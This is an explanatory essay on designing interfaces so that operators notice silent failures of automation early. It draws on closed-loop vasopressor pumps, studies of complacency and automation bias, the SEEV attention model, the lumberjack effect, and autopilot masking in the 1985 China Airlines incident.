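# Designing interfaces so that operators notice automation failures early

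## What the operator of an automated system has to notice

An automated system does routine work that a person used to do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, keeping a car in its lane or adjusting the dose of a drug. It usually has a human operator in charge, such as a nurse, an anaesthetist, a pilot, a driver or someone in the control room of a chemical plant. The operator has to notice when the automation stops, acts wrongly or meets conditions it cannot handle, and then step in. Much of the information they need comes through the interface, which consists of the displays, the alarms and the procedures for handing control back. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how the design of the machines helps or hinders them.

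### A pump that adjusts its own dose

Blood pressure often falls during surgery, and anaesthetists raise it with a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports that people adjusting the drug by hand typically respond more than two minutes after the pressure drops. It also cites observations in which norepinephrine infusions were outside their target range for about half of the treatment time.

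A closed-loop device takes over the job of adjusting treatment from the clinician. It measures a bodily variable, compares it with a target the clinician has set, and changes the treatment to reduce the difference. In a device that controls blood pressure, the sensor is a catheter in an artery, a finger cuff or an ordinary arm cuff. The control algorithm converts the reading into a dose, and the actuator, an infusion pump, delivers the drug into a vein. The display shows the operator the pressure, the target, the infusion rate and any other information the designer included.

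Most norepinephrine systems for major surgery use a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure*, a feasibility study in anaesthetised dogs, sets one out in full. If *e* is the target pressure minus the measured pressure, then

infusion rate = *K*p × (*e* + *K*i ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d d*e*/d*t*)

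The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The three constants set the weight of each term. This system also enlarges *e* whenever the pressure is below target, so that it corrects low pressure more strongly than high pressure.

Such devices control blood pressure well. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, twelve patients had abdominal surgery with a target systolic pressure of 130 mmHg. Their pressure stayed within 10% of the target for a median of 92.4% of the operation and fell below that band for 1.8%. A study of twelve patients with no comparison group is weak evidence, but in the trials that Felippe and colleagues reviewed, patients had low pressure for under 2% of the time with PID control and for 12–26% with manual control. The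 operator of a good pump therefore sees a normal reading nearly all the time.

*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* separates loops that regulate something inside the device, such as the oxygen content of the gas a ventilator delivers, from physiological loops, which regulate something in the patient. A physiological loop is harder to supervise than most machinery because the patient is part of it. It can go wrong because a component fails, or because the patient has changed while every component works.

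### From doing to supervising

According to *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a review of devices that give intravenous fluid, designers hope that closed-loop devices will free clinicians from tasks that take much attention but little thought, so that they can plan the patient's care. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how else automation changes the operator's job.

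Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, began with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that probably includes the hardest ones. The operator also has two new duties, which are to check that the automation is working and to take over when it is not.

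Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. When an anaesthetist who has not adjusted norepinephrine by hand for months takes over from the pump and the pressure swings, it is hard to tell whether the patient or the anaesthetist's corrections are the cause. The takeover also happens when something is already wrong, so it calls for more skill than usual.

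Knowledge of the current situation fades too. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from automation at short notice has no time to do this.

Watching has a difficulty of its own. The hospital bought the controller because it adjusts the drug faster and more precisely than a person can, so no person can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. (People are also poor at watching for rare events, a subject for the next section.)

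Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements, and how much a given skill fades in a given job has to be measured. But the reasoning applies fairly directly to medicine. Felippe and colleagues cite as an advantage of automatic vasopressor control that it could let practitioners with limited experience approach the results of expert anaesthetists. If so, those practitioners will have to take over when the control fails. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, finds Bainbridge's warnings still relevant to AI systems and adds new ones, including the difficulty of understanding such systems at all.

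### Three levels of awareness

Endsley, a human factors researcher, also gave the standard account of situation awareness, which is what an operator needs to have in mind. The account divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will come next. Prineas (2025), in a review for clinicians, matches these levels to examination, diagnosis and prognosis.

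Suppose the pump is holding a patient's mean pressure at 70 mmHg, and over twenty minutes the infusion rate has doubled.

- **Perception.** The anaesthetist sees the pressure and the rate, and also sees that the rate has doubled. A display that shows only the current rate makes that last part a feat of memory.
- **Understanding.** The patient now needs twice as much drug for the same pressure. Perhaps the patient is bleeding, or the anaesthetic is too deep, or the drug is leaking from a loose connection and never reaches the vein.
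- **Anticipation.** If the trend goes on, the pump will reach its maximum rate, and after that the pressure will fall.

An anaesthetist who looks only at the pressure fails at the first level, perception, and the other two levels cannot make up for it. The pump also doesn't show all the evidence. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* says that clinicians have to perceive the patient's appearance, the charts, the team's talk and the surgical field, as well as the monitors. At each level, the anaesthetist has to keep track of the pump's controller as well as the patient: what the controller is doing, why, and how much room it has left.

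Researchers use two terms for how trust in automation erodes this awareness. The first, complacency, means checking an automated system less often or less carefully because one trusts it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some norm requires, and this harms performance. The second condition is hard to apply because someone has to decide how often is enough. For example, checking the infusion rate every ten minutes may be sensible when a patient is stable but negligent if the patient is bleeding.

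Automation bias is accepting what an automated system indicates without checking it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it. A complacent anaesthetist has not looked at the pump for a quarter of an hour, whereas one with automation bias has read "signal good" and does not feel for a pulse although the patient has turned pale. Complacency and automation bias often occur together, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both. They need different remedies in an interface, though, because a more prominent display might help the complacent anaesthetist but would not help the other if the displayed information is wrong.

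### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that it is too narrow to define automation failure as the breakdown of a part, and use three aviation safety events to show what that definition leaves out. They also reject defining it as any behaviour that surprises the operator, because a term that broad is of little use for predicting how people will respond.

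*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a scheme with three categories of automation failure. Elementary failures are isolated faults in the automation or one of its components. Systemic failures arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions. The third category is breakdowns in the interaction between the automation and the people using it. Slips and misconceptions by people and organisations come under a separate, fourth heading. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* would extend the analysis to whole systems of several people and several machines. An operating theatre is one such system.

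These categories sort failures by mechanism, which suits a researcher designing an experiment, but an operator does not see mechanisms. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that an engineer may not regard a sensor as part of the automation proper, while an operator regards any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure of the automation. Sorting failures by what the operator can see is therefore more useful for interface design.

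In an **announced stop**, the device detects a problem, sounds an alarm and stops automatic control. In an early system that Felippe and colleagues describe, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients because the blood-pressure monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the cuff. Stops like these are a nuisance and may come at a bad moment, but the operator learns of them at once, though they still have to take over.

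In a **silent wrong action**, the automation does the wrong thing without alerting the operator. Felippe and colleagues found reports of faulty communication between controller and pump that delayed or lost dose changes. If the screen shows the rate the controller ordered instead of the rate the pump delivers, it looks correct throughout the failure.

The operator has to notice when the controller is responding correctly to a wrong measurement. The pressure transducer of an arterial catheter has to sit level with the heart. If it slips 10 cm lower, it reads about 7 mmHg too high, and the controller gives too little drug even though it is working as designed. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that an arm cuff of the wrong size also gives the controller false readings. Some controllers hold the last valid reading when the signal drops out. Felippe and colleagues accept this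 for very short gaps but call it hazardous for long ones, because the old reading makes the loop look stable.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the wing seemed close to stalling. It acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted, and a sensor gave a high reading for the wing's angle to the airflow. In both 737 MAX crashes, the sensor was wrong. In slides for SINTEF (2024), a Norwegian research institute, Skraaning states that the automation "worked flawlessly" according to its design and that it failed when given unreliable input. Van Paassen and colleagues note that the sensor indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who saw both facts would have concluded that the sensor was broken, but the pilots' instruments did not show the sensor's reading.

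An automated system is **operating at the edge of what it can handle** when conditions have moved away from those its designers assumed, even if nothing has broken and no single reading is badly wrong. For instance, finger cuffs lose accuracy when the vessels in the hand narrow, and vasopressors narrow vessels. Felippe and colleagues also describe a system called ADIVA, which extended an older one with logic that sped up or slowed down each dose according to the trend in pressure. On noisy finger-cuff signals, the extra logic made control worse, raising the typical deviation from target from 9.5% to 13.1%. A controller at the edge may also keep the pressure normal by responding more and more strongly to a growing problem. This is called masking and is discussed in a later section.

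The last three kinds are silent failures when the system does not announce them, and they are the main concern of early detection. The boundaries between them are loose (a finger cuff that drifts far enough has become a wrong measurement), and researchers have hardly tested whether operators respond differently to different failure mechanisms. Still, Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that an interface has to convey both the cases in which automation fails and those in which it "performs as designed" but the result is still unsafe.

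### How early is early

Noticing is the first of three steps. A lost signal, an unstable controller and a delayed pump command can all produce the same fall in pressure, as Felippe and colleagues observe, so the operator who has seen the fall still has to find the cause and then act on it. All of this has to fit into the time available:

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time to harm

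The clock starts when the failure begins, which may be well before anything on the display changes. Action time runs until the action has worked. For a change in a norepinephrine infusion, Felippe and colleagues give three to five minutes from the adjustment to its effect on the pressure, and for a single injected dose of phenylephrine, another vasopressor, one to three minutes. (They also give 10 to 30 seconds as the whole delay, up to the therapeutic effect, for the fastest automatic loops. The two figures do not fit together unless the shorter one stops at the first sign of a response.)

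Suppose a failure will harm the patient after ten minutes, finding the cause takes two minutes, and a corrected infusion takes five to work. That leaves three minutes to detect the failure. Felippe and colleagues recommend an alert after two missed readings in a row. With an arm cuff that measures once a minute, that alert takes two of the three minutes. An arterial catheter gives a reading with every heartbeat, which leaves the operator nearly all of the three minutes.

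Detection is early if it leaves enough time to diagnose the failure and act before harm occurs. Thirty seconds may be early for an infusion pump but far too late for a car. Harm seldom begins at a precise moment. For example, injury from low blood pressure is associated with total exposure, so a designer has to choose how much exposure to tolerate and work back from that limit to decide how soon the operator must notice a failure.

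Bainbridge noted that operators can sometimes "buy time" before they find the fault by using a response they have practised until it is automatic. For example, an anaesthetist can inject phenylephrine first and look for the fault while it works. This helps only if the response is safe whatever the cause. Phenylephrine is not safe if the patient's true blood pressure is already high and the sensor is reading low. Bainbridge also wrote that a person can handle a failure if the process can be left for several minutes while someone works out what is happening. If the process fails within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do. Bainbridge advised against building the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

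## Why people miss the failures of reliable automation

When flight crews lose awareness of a situation, they have usually failed to notice something. Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incidents that people in aviation reported to a US safety database between January 1986 and May 1992 (cited in MITRE's 2021 report on complacency). *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that most of the breakdowns in situation awareness happened at the first level, perception.

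Gawron's 2019 list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents linked to automation is consistent with this. In 58% of them, the crew had lost track of the situation while the automation was doing the work. In 27% they were confused about what the automation was doing, and in 36% they had trouble directing it (some cases had more than one problem). Both collections contain only flights on which something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often crews catch a failure in time.

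### Where an operator looks

An operator with several displays can look at only one of them at a time. The SEEV model predicts which one. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates human operators. The chance that the operator looks at a given place is

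P(look) = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V

The capital letters describe the place, and the small letters are weights that set how much each property counts.

Salience (S) is how strongly an event at that place attracts attention. In the NASA program it runs from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for something that flashes. A display on which nothing is happening has no salience. Effort (EF), the only term that makes a person less likely to look, is the angle between that place and where the person is now looking, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1.

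Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something to change in a given place. Because the model has no data on expectations, it uses the actual rate of change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Value (V) is the sum, across the operator's tasks, of each task's importance multiplied by the place's relevance to it. Gore and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has to avoid a collision (importance 0.8) and also hold speed and heading (importance 0.2). The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The main flight display is relevant only to the second task, at 0.4, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

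(The sum can be more than 1 or less than 0, so it is really a score. The higher a place scores, the likelier it is to get the next look.)

Suppose an anaesthetist is facing the patient monitor, and the screen of the vasopressor pump, which shows the infusion rate, is 60 degrees off to the side. Set all the weights to 1 and the value of the pump's screen to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they use the scales of the NASA program. In the first weeks the anaesthetist half expects trouble, so expectancy is moderate, at 0.67, and the score of the pump's screen is

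0 − 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 0.5

After months without a fault, expectancy has fallen to zero:

0 − 0.67 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.17

The pump matters as much as it did before, but the anaesthetist now seldom looks at it. If it flashes an alert, salience raises its score by 4 to 3.83, which will be higher than the score of nearly anything else in the room. If it fails without an alert, the score stays at −0.17.

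One way reliable automation lowers expectancy is by smoothing out whatever it controls. Gore and colleagues point out that a pilot in a steady controlled descent expects no surprises from the altimeter, because the rate of descent is constant, and the altimeter's expectancy in the model is therefore zero. The blood pressure of a patient on a good pump is about as predictable.

People also miss failures because they are rare. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, estimates its chance on the next trial as 1/(*n* + 2). After 10 uneventful operations that is 1 in 12, and after 200 it is 1 in 202. Suppose an anaesthetist's pump fails silently in one operation out of 500. Then about two thirds of anaesthetists will get through their first 200 operations without a failure, since (499/500)^200 is about 0.67. They will have no experience of what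 a failure looks like, and they will have good reason to direct their attention elsewhere.

The model predicts eye movements fairly well. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek found a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual distribution of pilots' attention in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator. An extended version, which also predicts whether someone notices a particular event, reached correlations above 0.95 in a simpler experiment on changes in cockpit indicators. The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used the same data to choose the model's settings.

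### Steady reliability and competing work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the experiment that first measured complacency. In four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, 40 people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while supervising an automatic monitor meant to detect system malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunction the monitor missed. For some, the monitor's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

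After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching a monitor's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. The event rate in SEEV cannot fully explain this. A monitor that is always poor misses more malfunctions than one that is poor half the time, so its operators should have expected more failures and looked more often. Variation itself seems to keep people checking, perhaps because they never settle on a fixed opinion of the machine.

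In a second experiment, participants only had to supervise the monitor. They caught its failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or varied. Having other work was therefore what hurt detection, and the long-standing idea that people cannot watch a reliable machine is too strong, at least for sessions of this length. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* similarly describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, and notes that the shift may be rational when the automation is very reliable.

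This is awkward for closed-loop devices, because the tasks that they free the anaesthetist to do are what draws attention away from the pump.

### The first failure and the later ones

If people miss failures because they don't expect them, they should miss the first failure more often than later ones, since after the first they know that failures happen. Wickens and colleagues tested this by pooling 25 flight-simulator studies in which pilots met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path or a warning light on the instrument panel. The pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones.

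The difference came entirely from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% of the first events and 23% of the later ones. For events on the cockpit instruments, they missed 41% both times. The researchers found this surprising and suspected that the two groups of studies differed in other ways. Even if they did, the result weakens the case that operators are especially likely to miss the first failure on a display, which is where they would see most automation failures. Still, 41% is a high miss rate for pilots who had already met a surprise, though many of the events were not automation failures.

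A display that attracts operators' attention draws it away from other things. In some of the studies, pilots flew with a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel to fly through. These pilots missed 55% of the first events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without the display.

### What a designer can change

Effort is the easiest term to reduce. If the designer moves the infusion rate from the pump's screen to the patient monitor, right beside the pressure, effort falls to almost nothing and the score in the example rises from −0.17 to 0.5, the same as when the pump was new. But an operator can look at a display without noticing what it shows. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites two studies that tried to eliminate complacency by putting the automated task in the centre of the screen, but it persisted.

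Expectancy is harder to raise, because nobody would make a pump less reliable to keep anaesthetists alert, even though the 1993 experiment suggests that this might work. A designer can instead display a variable that still changes. While the pump compensates for a bleed, the pressure stays flat but the infusion rate climbs, so a graph of the rate gives the anaesthetist a reason to look at it again. Training can also raise expectancy by letting operators experience failures in a simulator before they face one at work.

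Salience works only for failures that something can detect. A device can flash when it loses its signal, but it cannot flash about an error it has no means of detecting, so a designer has to add a second source of information or make the inconsistency visible to the operator. (Displays that show what the automation is sensing and doing are one way, and a later section covers them.)

Value depends mostly on the operator's tasks. If supervising the pump is no one's specific task, its screen has little value in the model, however important the drug is. A hospital can raise that value by making a check of the infusion rate a separate task, done at set times or at set stages of the operation. The screen is then the most relevant thing to look at for the few seconds each check lasts.

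### When the automation does more of the work

Automation may only gather information, or it may also interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. At each of these stages, it can leave more or less of the work to the person. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for a combined measure, which is higher when the machine does more of the work and when it takes over the later stages. A closed-loop vasopressor pump is near the top because it measures blood pressure, decides how much drug to give and delivers it by itself.

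Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues that varied the degree of automation. The 36 participants moved a simulated robotic arm, like those used in space, past an obstacle to a target. They had to work out its position from three camera views, which is difficult. They did this in one of three ways:

- by hand
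- by hand, with an orange line on the screen that showed the recommended path
- with an autopilot that followed the orange line while they supervised

Participants practised for several hours with automation that never made a mistake, then did seven trials. The first six went well. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the orange line led into a table and the autopilot followed it. Operators in the manual condition were given the wrong coordinates to steer to. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed. Bad data had caused a silent failure, as it did with the slipped blood-pressure sensor.

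While everything worked, the autopilot gave the fastest and most accurate results, and the orange line came second. The order reversed on the seventh trial, when the automation failed, and people supervising the autopilot did worst at keeping the arm away from the table and the hazard zone. For this task, showing people where to go gave part of the benefit of automation, and when it failed, they did only slightly worse than people using manual control.

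The team also used SEEV to predict how often people would miss the error in each condition. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results, but this means little because there were only three conditions. People missed the error more often than the model predicted. The model assumes that a person who looks at the faulty path will see that it is faulty, but Wickens comments that the eyes are attending while the mind is not.

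A higher degree of automation gives better results while it works and worse ones when it fails. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. For each one, the team ranked both the degrees and the results, then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. They then averaged the taus.

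| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Mean tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages for performance and situation awareness were statistically significant, though awareness only barely (p = 0.049), and the average for workload just missed significance (p = 0.056). Results varied a good deal between experiments. With more automation, awareness fell in five, did not change in four and rose in two. The method also ignored the size of an effect, counting a difference too small to be significant as a tie and a huge difference the same as a modest one.

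Performance after a breakdown seemed to fall most steeply when automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. Among the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That result has strongly influenced advice to designers to keep people involved in decisions, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

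A more basic limitation for early detection is that "performance after a breakdown" meant performance after the automation had stopped completely and the person had to do the job by hand. This is closest to what the previous section called an announced stop. It tests whether people can still do the work and how quickly they catch up with the situation, but someone can notice the breakdown immediately and still do badly at both. The nearest thing to evidence on silent failures is in the awareness figure, an average of −0.29. It combines direct questions about the situation with errors such as missing a problem that the automation had not reported or following its wrong advice, and doesn't separate the two.

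### Whether the effect holds for experts

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these findings apply to skilled people doing complicated work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four experiments show little sign of a lumberjack effect. Airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and only their study looked at what happened after the automation failed.

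They also report that people who build and run automated systems have tried sorting automation into levels and given up. Several airlines based policies on a fixed sequence of automation levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit a sequence. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the idea of levels useful, and nobody did.

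Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts come from long experience of nuclear control rooms. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. They tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of professional operators ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system, using a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, starting from fully manual. In each scenario a valve failed to close. Crews handled the fault about equally well at every degree, and their measured situation awareness rose with more automation.

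Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system itself kept working. More help from a working system ought to make a fault easier to manage.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various plant variables were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings of how far "out of the loop" they felt did get worse with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
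- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure performance when nothing was wrong, so it could not show a trade-off.

The first criticism is weaker than it looks. To the operator, a procedure system that carries on while a valve is stuck open has met conditions it cannot handle, and automation often fails this way in practice. The criticisms of the awareness measure and the number of crews are harder to answer. The same crews also went through four scenarios with much the same kind of fault, so only the first stuck valve could have surprised them much. They also had no other task competing for their attention, and the 1993 experiment found no complacency under that condition, even in the laboratory.

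Small samples weaken the evidence on both sides, though. One study that Jamieson and Skraaning cite as evidence of no effect had six participants, and another had three in each condition. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, and they call it an open question whether the effect applies to complex work.

Neither the meta-analysis nor the nuclear experiment tested the case that matters most for a vasopressor pump, in which experienced clinicians are busy with other work and a pump that has long been reliable fails once, silently and unexpectedly. A study of this case would have to measure how long the clinicians take to notice the failure, separately from how well they treat the patient afterwards. The robotic-arm experiment is the closest match so far, but its participants had a few hours of practice on a simulator.

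## How automatic control can hide a worsening condition

An anaesthetist who checks the blood pressure every minute can still miss that a patient is bleeding, because the automatic vasopressor pump gives more drug as the patient loses blood and keeps the pressure on target. Bainbridge described the same masking in process plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a gradual failure until the trend is beyond control, making it harder to identify than a sudden breakdown.

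### A bleed behind a normal pressure

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that all effects are linear. A patient's mean pressure is 75 mmHg, and the low-pressure alarm sounds at 60. The pump is delivering 2 units of drug a minute and can deliver up to 10. Each increase of 1 unit a minute raises the pressure by 4 mmHg. Then a slow bleed starts, which on its own would lower the pressure by 1 mmHg a minute. To cancel it, the controller has to raise the pump's rate by a quarter of a unit every minute.

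| Minutes since the bleed began | Pressure if the rate stays at 2 | Pressure with the controller | Drug rate with the controller | Pump capacity still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 71 | 75 | 3 | 70% |
| 15 | 60 (alarm) | 75 | 5.75 | 42.5% |
| 32 | 43 | 75 | 10 | 0% |
| 47 | 28 | 60 (alarm) | 10 | 0% |

The pump has 8 units to spare, enough to make up for a loss of 8 × 4 = 32 mmHg, so the pressure stays flat for 32 minutes. Then the pump reaches its maximum (engineers call this saturation), and the pressure suddenly starts to fall at the full 1 mmHg a minute. The alarm comes at 47 minutes instead of 15. The controller has delayed it by

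delay = spare drug rate × effect per unit ÷ speed of the disturbance

A more powerful pump therefore hides a slow bleed for longer. A fast bleed, at 8 mmHg a minute, stays hidden for only 4 minutes.

The pump keeps the patient's pressure normal for those 32 minutes, as intended, but this also delays the alarm. Without the controller, the alarm sounds at 15 minutes, when the anaesthetist still has 8 units of drug in reserve. With the controller, it sounds at 47 minutes, when the bleed has done three times as much damage and there is no reserve left, so the anaesthetist can't turn up the drug. In both cases, the pressure will reach 50 mmHg ten minutes after the alarm if nobody acts.

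A display that flags a 50% rise in the drug rate would warn at 4 minutes, when the rate reaches 3 units. That is 43 minutes before the pressure alarm.

The control algorithm affects how well the pressure hides the bleed. Felippe and colleagues describe a simple controller that sets the infusion rate, in millilitres an hour, to 3 × (10 − *e*), where *e* is the percentage by which the pressure is above target. It runs the pump at 30 when the pressure is on target and cannot reach its maximum of 60 until the pressure is 10% too low, so the operator would see the pressure fall before the pump reached its limit. A PID controller controls the pressure better but hides the bleed more completely, because its integral term keeps accumulating the error, and raising the dose, until the error is gone.

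### An autopilot at its limit

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

The aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right because it had more thrust on the left. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings. It held the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further left. In the minute after the engine went out completely, the wheel moved from about 7° to 22.9°, the most the autopilot could apply, while the aircraft stayed in a nearly constant left bank of about 3°.

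The aircraft then began to roll to the right. It was level 15 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, banked 23° to the right after 50 seconds, and banked 64° after 67 seconds, when the captain disconnected the autopilot. Within a few seconds the control wheel returned to the centre, which removed the autopilot's correction. The aircraft rolled over and dived, and the captain did not stabilise it until about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

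The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Apart from the falling airspeed, which the captain was watching, only the position of the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. Pilots do not normally check the wheel when they scan their instruments, and this captain was not holding it. Under Boeing's training manual, though, pilots were supposed to use the wheel as a gauge after an engine failure on autopilot, adjusting the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred.

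Masking explains only the first part of this accident. After the autopilot reached its limit, the attitude indicator showed a growing right bank for about 50 seconds. The captain was focused on the airspeed indicator next to it and did not notice how steep the bank had become. A gauge showing how much control the autopilot was applying would have given an earlier warning, but with so much attention on airspeed, the captain might have missed that too.

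Making the autopilot disconnect at a set limit does not solve the problem either. In 1997, ice and low airspeed brought down a Comair Embraer 120 in Michigan, killing all 29 people on board, according to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures* describes the autopilot turning the wheel against a growing left roll. The bank had reached 45° when the autopilot disconnected, and it then steepened to 140°.

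### Showing the controller's effort

A display can counter masking by showing the controller's output next to the variable it controls. For the vasopressor pump, the output is the drug rate. For a ventilator that adjusts oxygen automatically, it is the concentration of oxygen in the gas. *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* reports that such a controller kept patients' blood oxygen in range whether their lungs were working well or badly. Operators can therefore tell much more about the lungs from the oxygen concentration than from the blood oxygen reading.

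The display should graph this effort over the last hour or so. A line at the patient's earlier rate makes a slow climb easier to see.

The operator also needs to know how much the controller has left. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, call this the capacity for maneuver. For a single actuator, such as a pump or the motor that moves a rudder, it is

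remaining margin = 1 − |*u*| / *u*max

where *u* is the present control input and *u*max is its limit. If there are several actuators, they use the one with the smallest margin. After 4 minutes of the bleed, the pump's margin has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7, which doesn't sound alarming. Expressed as time, it is more useful: at the present trend, the pump will reach its maximum in (10 − 3) ÷ 0.25 = 28 minutes. The designer should use the lowest limit that applies, since many controllers have a dose cap in their software. With a cap of 6 units, this pump would saturate after 16 minutes.

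Eraslan and colleagues also offer an alternative to a fixed threshold such as 50%. Their model of a pilot takes over when the margin's rate of change is more than three standard deviations from its average in normal flight. In a pump, a rule like this would respond to a small climb in a patient whose needs had been steady, but tolerate bigger changes in a patient whose needs had varied. They tested their ideas in simulations with an airline pilot and several students, and report more accurate flying and more remaining capacity. But in the experiment on taking over from the autopilot, participants heard a sound when it was time to take over, so the experiment can't show whether people notice a shrinking margin unprompted.

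Felippe and colleagues describe a version of the simple controller that gave each minute's dose as one quick injection, and it kept the pressure slightly closer to target than a continuous infusion did. With such a pump, the momentary rate is a poor measure of how much the controller is compensating because it jumps between zero and a high value. The display should instead show the total dose over the last ten minutes or so. A running total since the start of the operation reveals a problem more slowly. In the example, it is only 25% above normal after 4 minutes, when the rate is already up by 50%, but it reaches three times the expected amount by 32 minutes.

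Good averages can hide oscillation. Felippe and colleagues report that an early controller, which only switched the drug on and off, kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of target while the pressure swung up and down. Delay is a common cause, because a controller working from old data corrects an error that has already passed and creates a new one in the opposite direction. Delays in the sensor, the filtering, the network and the pump add up, so a controller that is stable with one hospital's equipment may oscillate with another's. A band showing the highest and lowest pressure and drug rate over the last few minutes would make the swings visible. If the band keeps widening, the operator has a reason to take over before the average changes.

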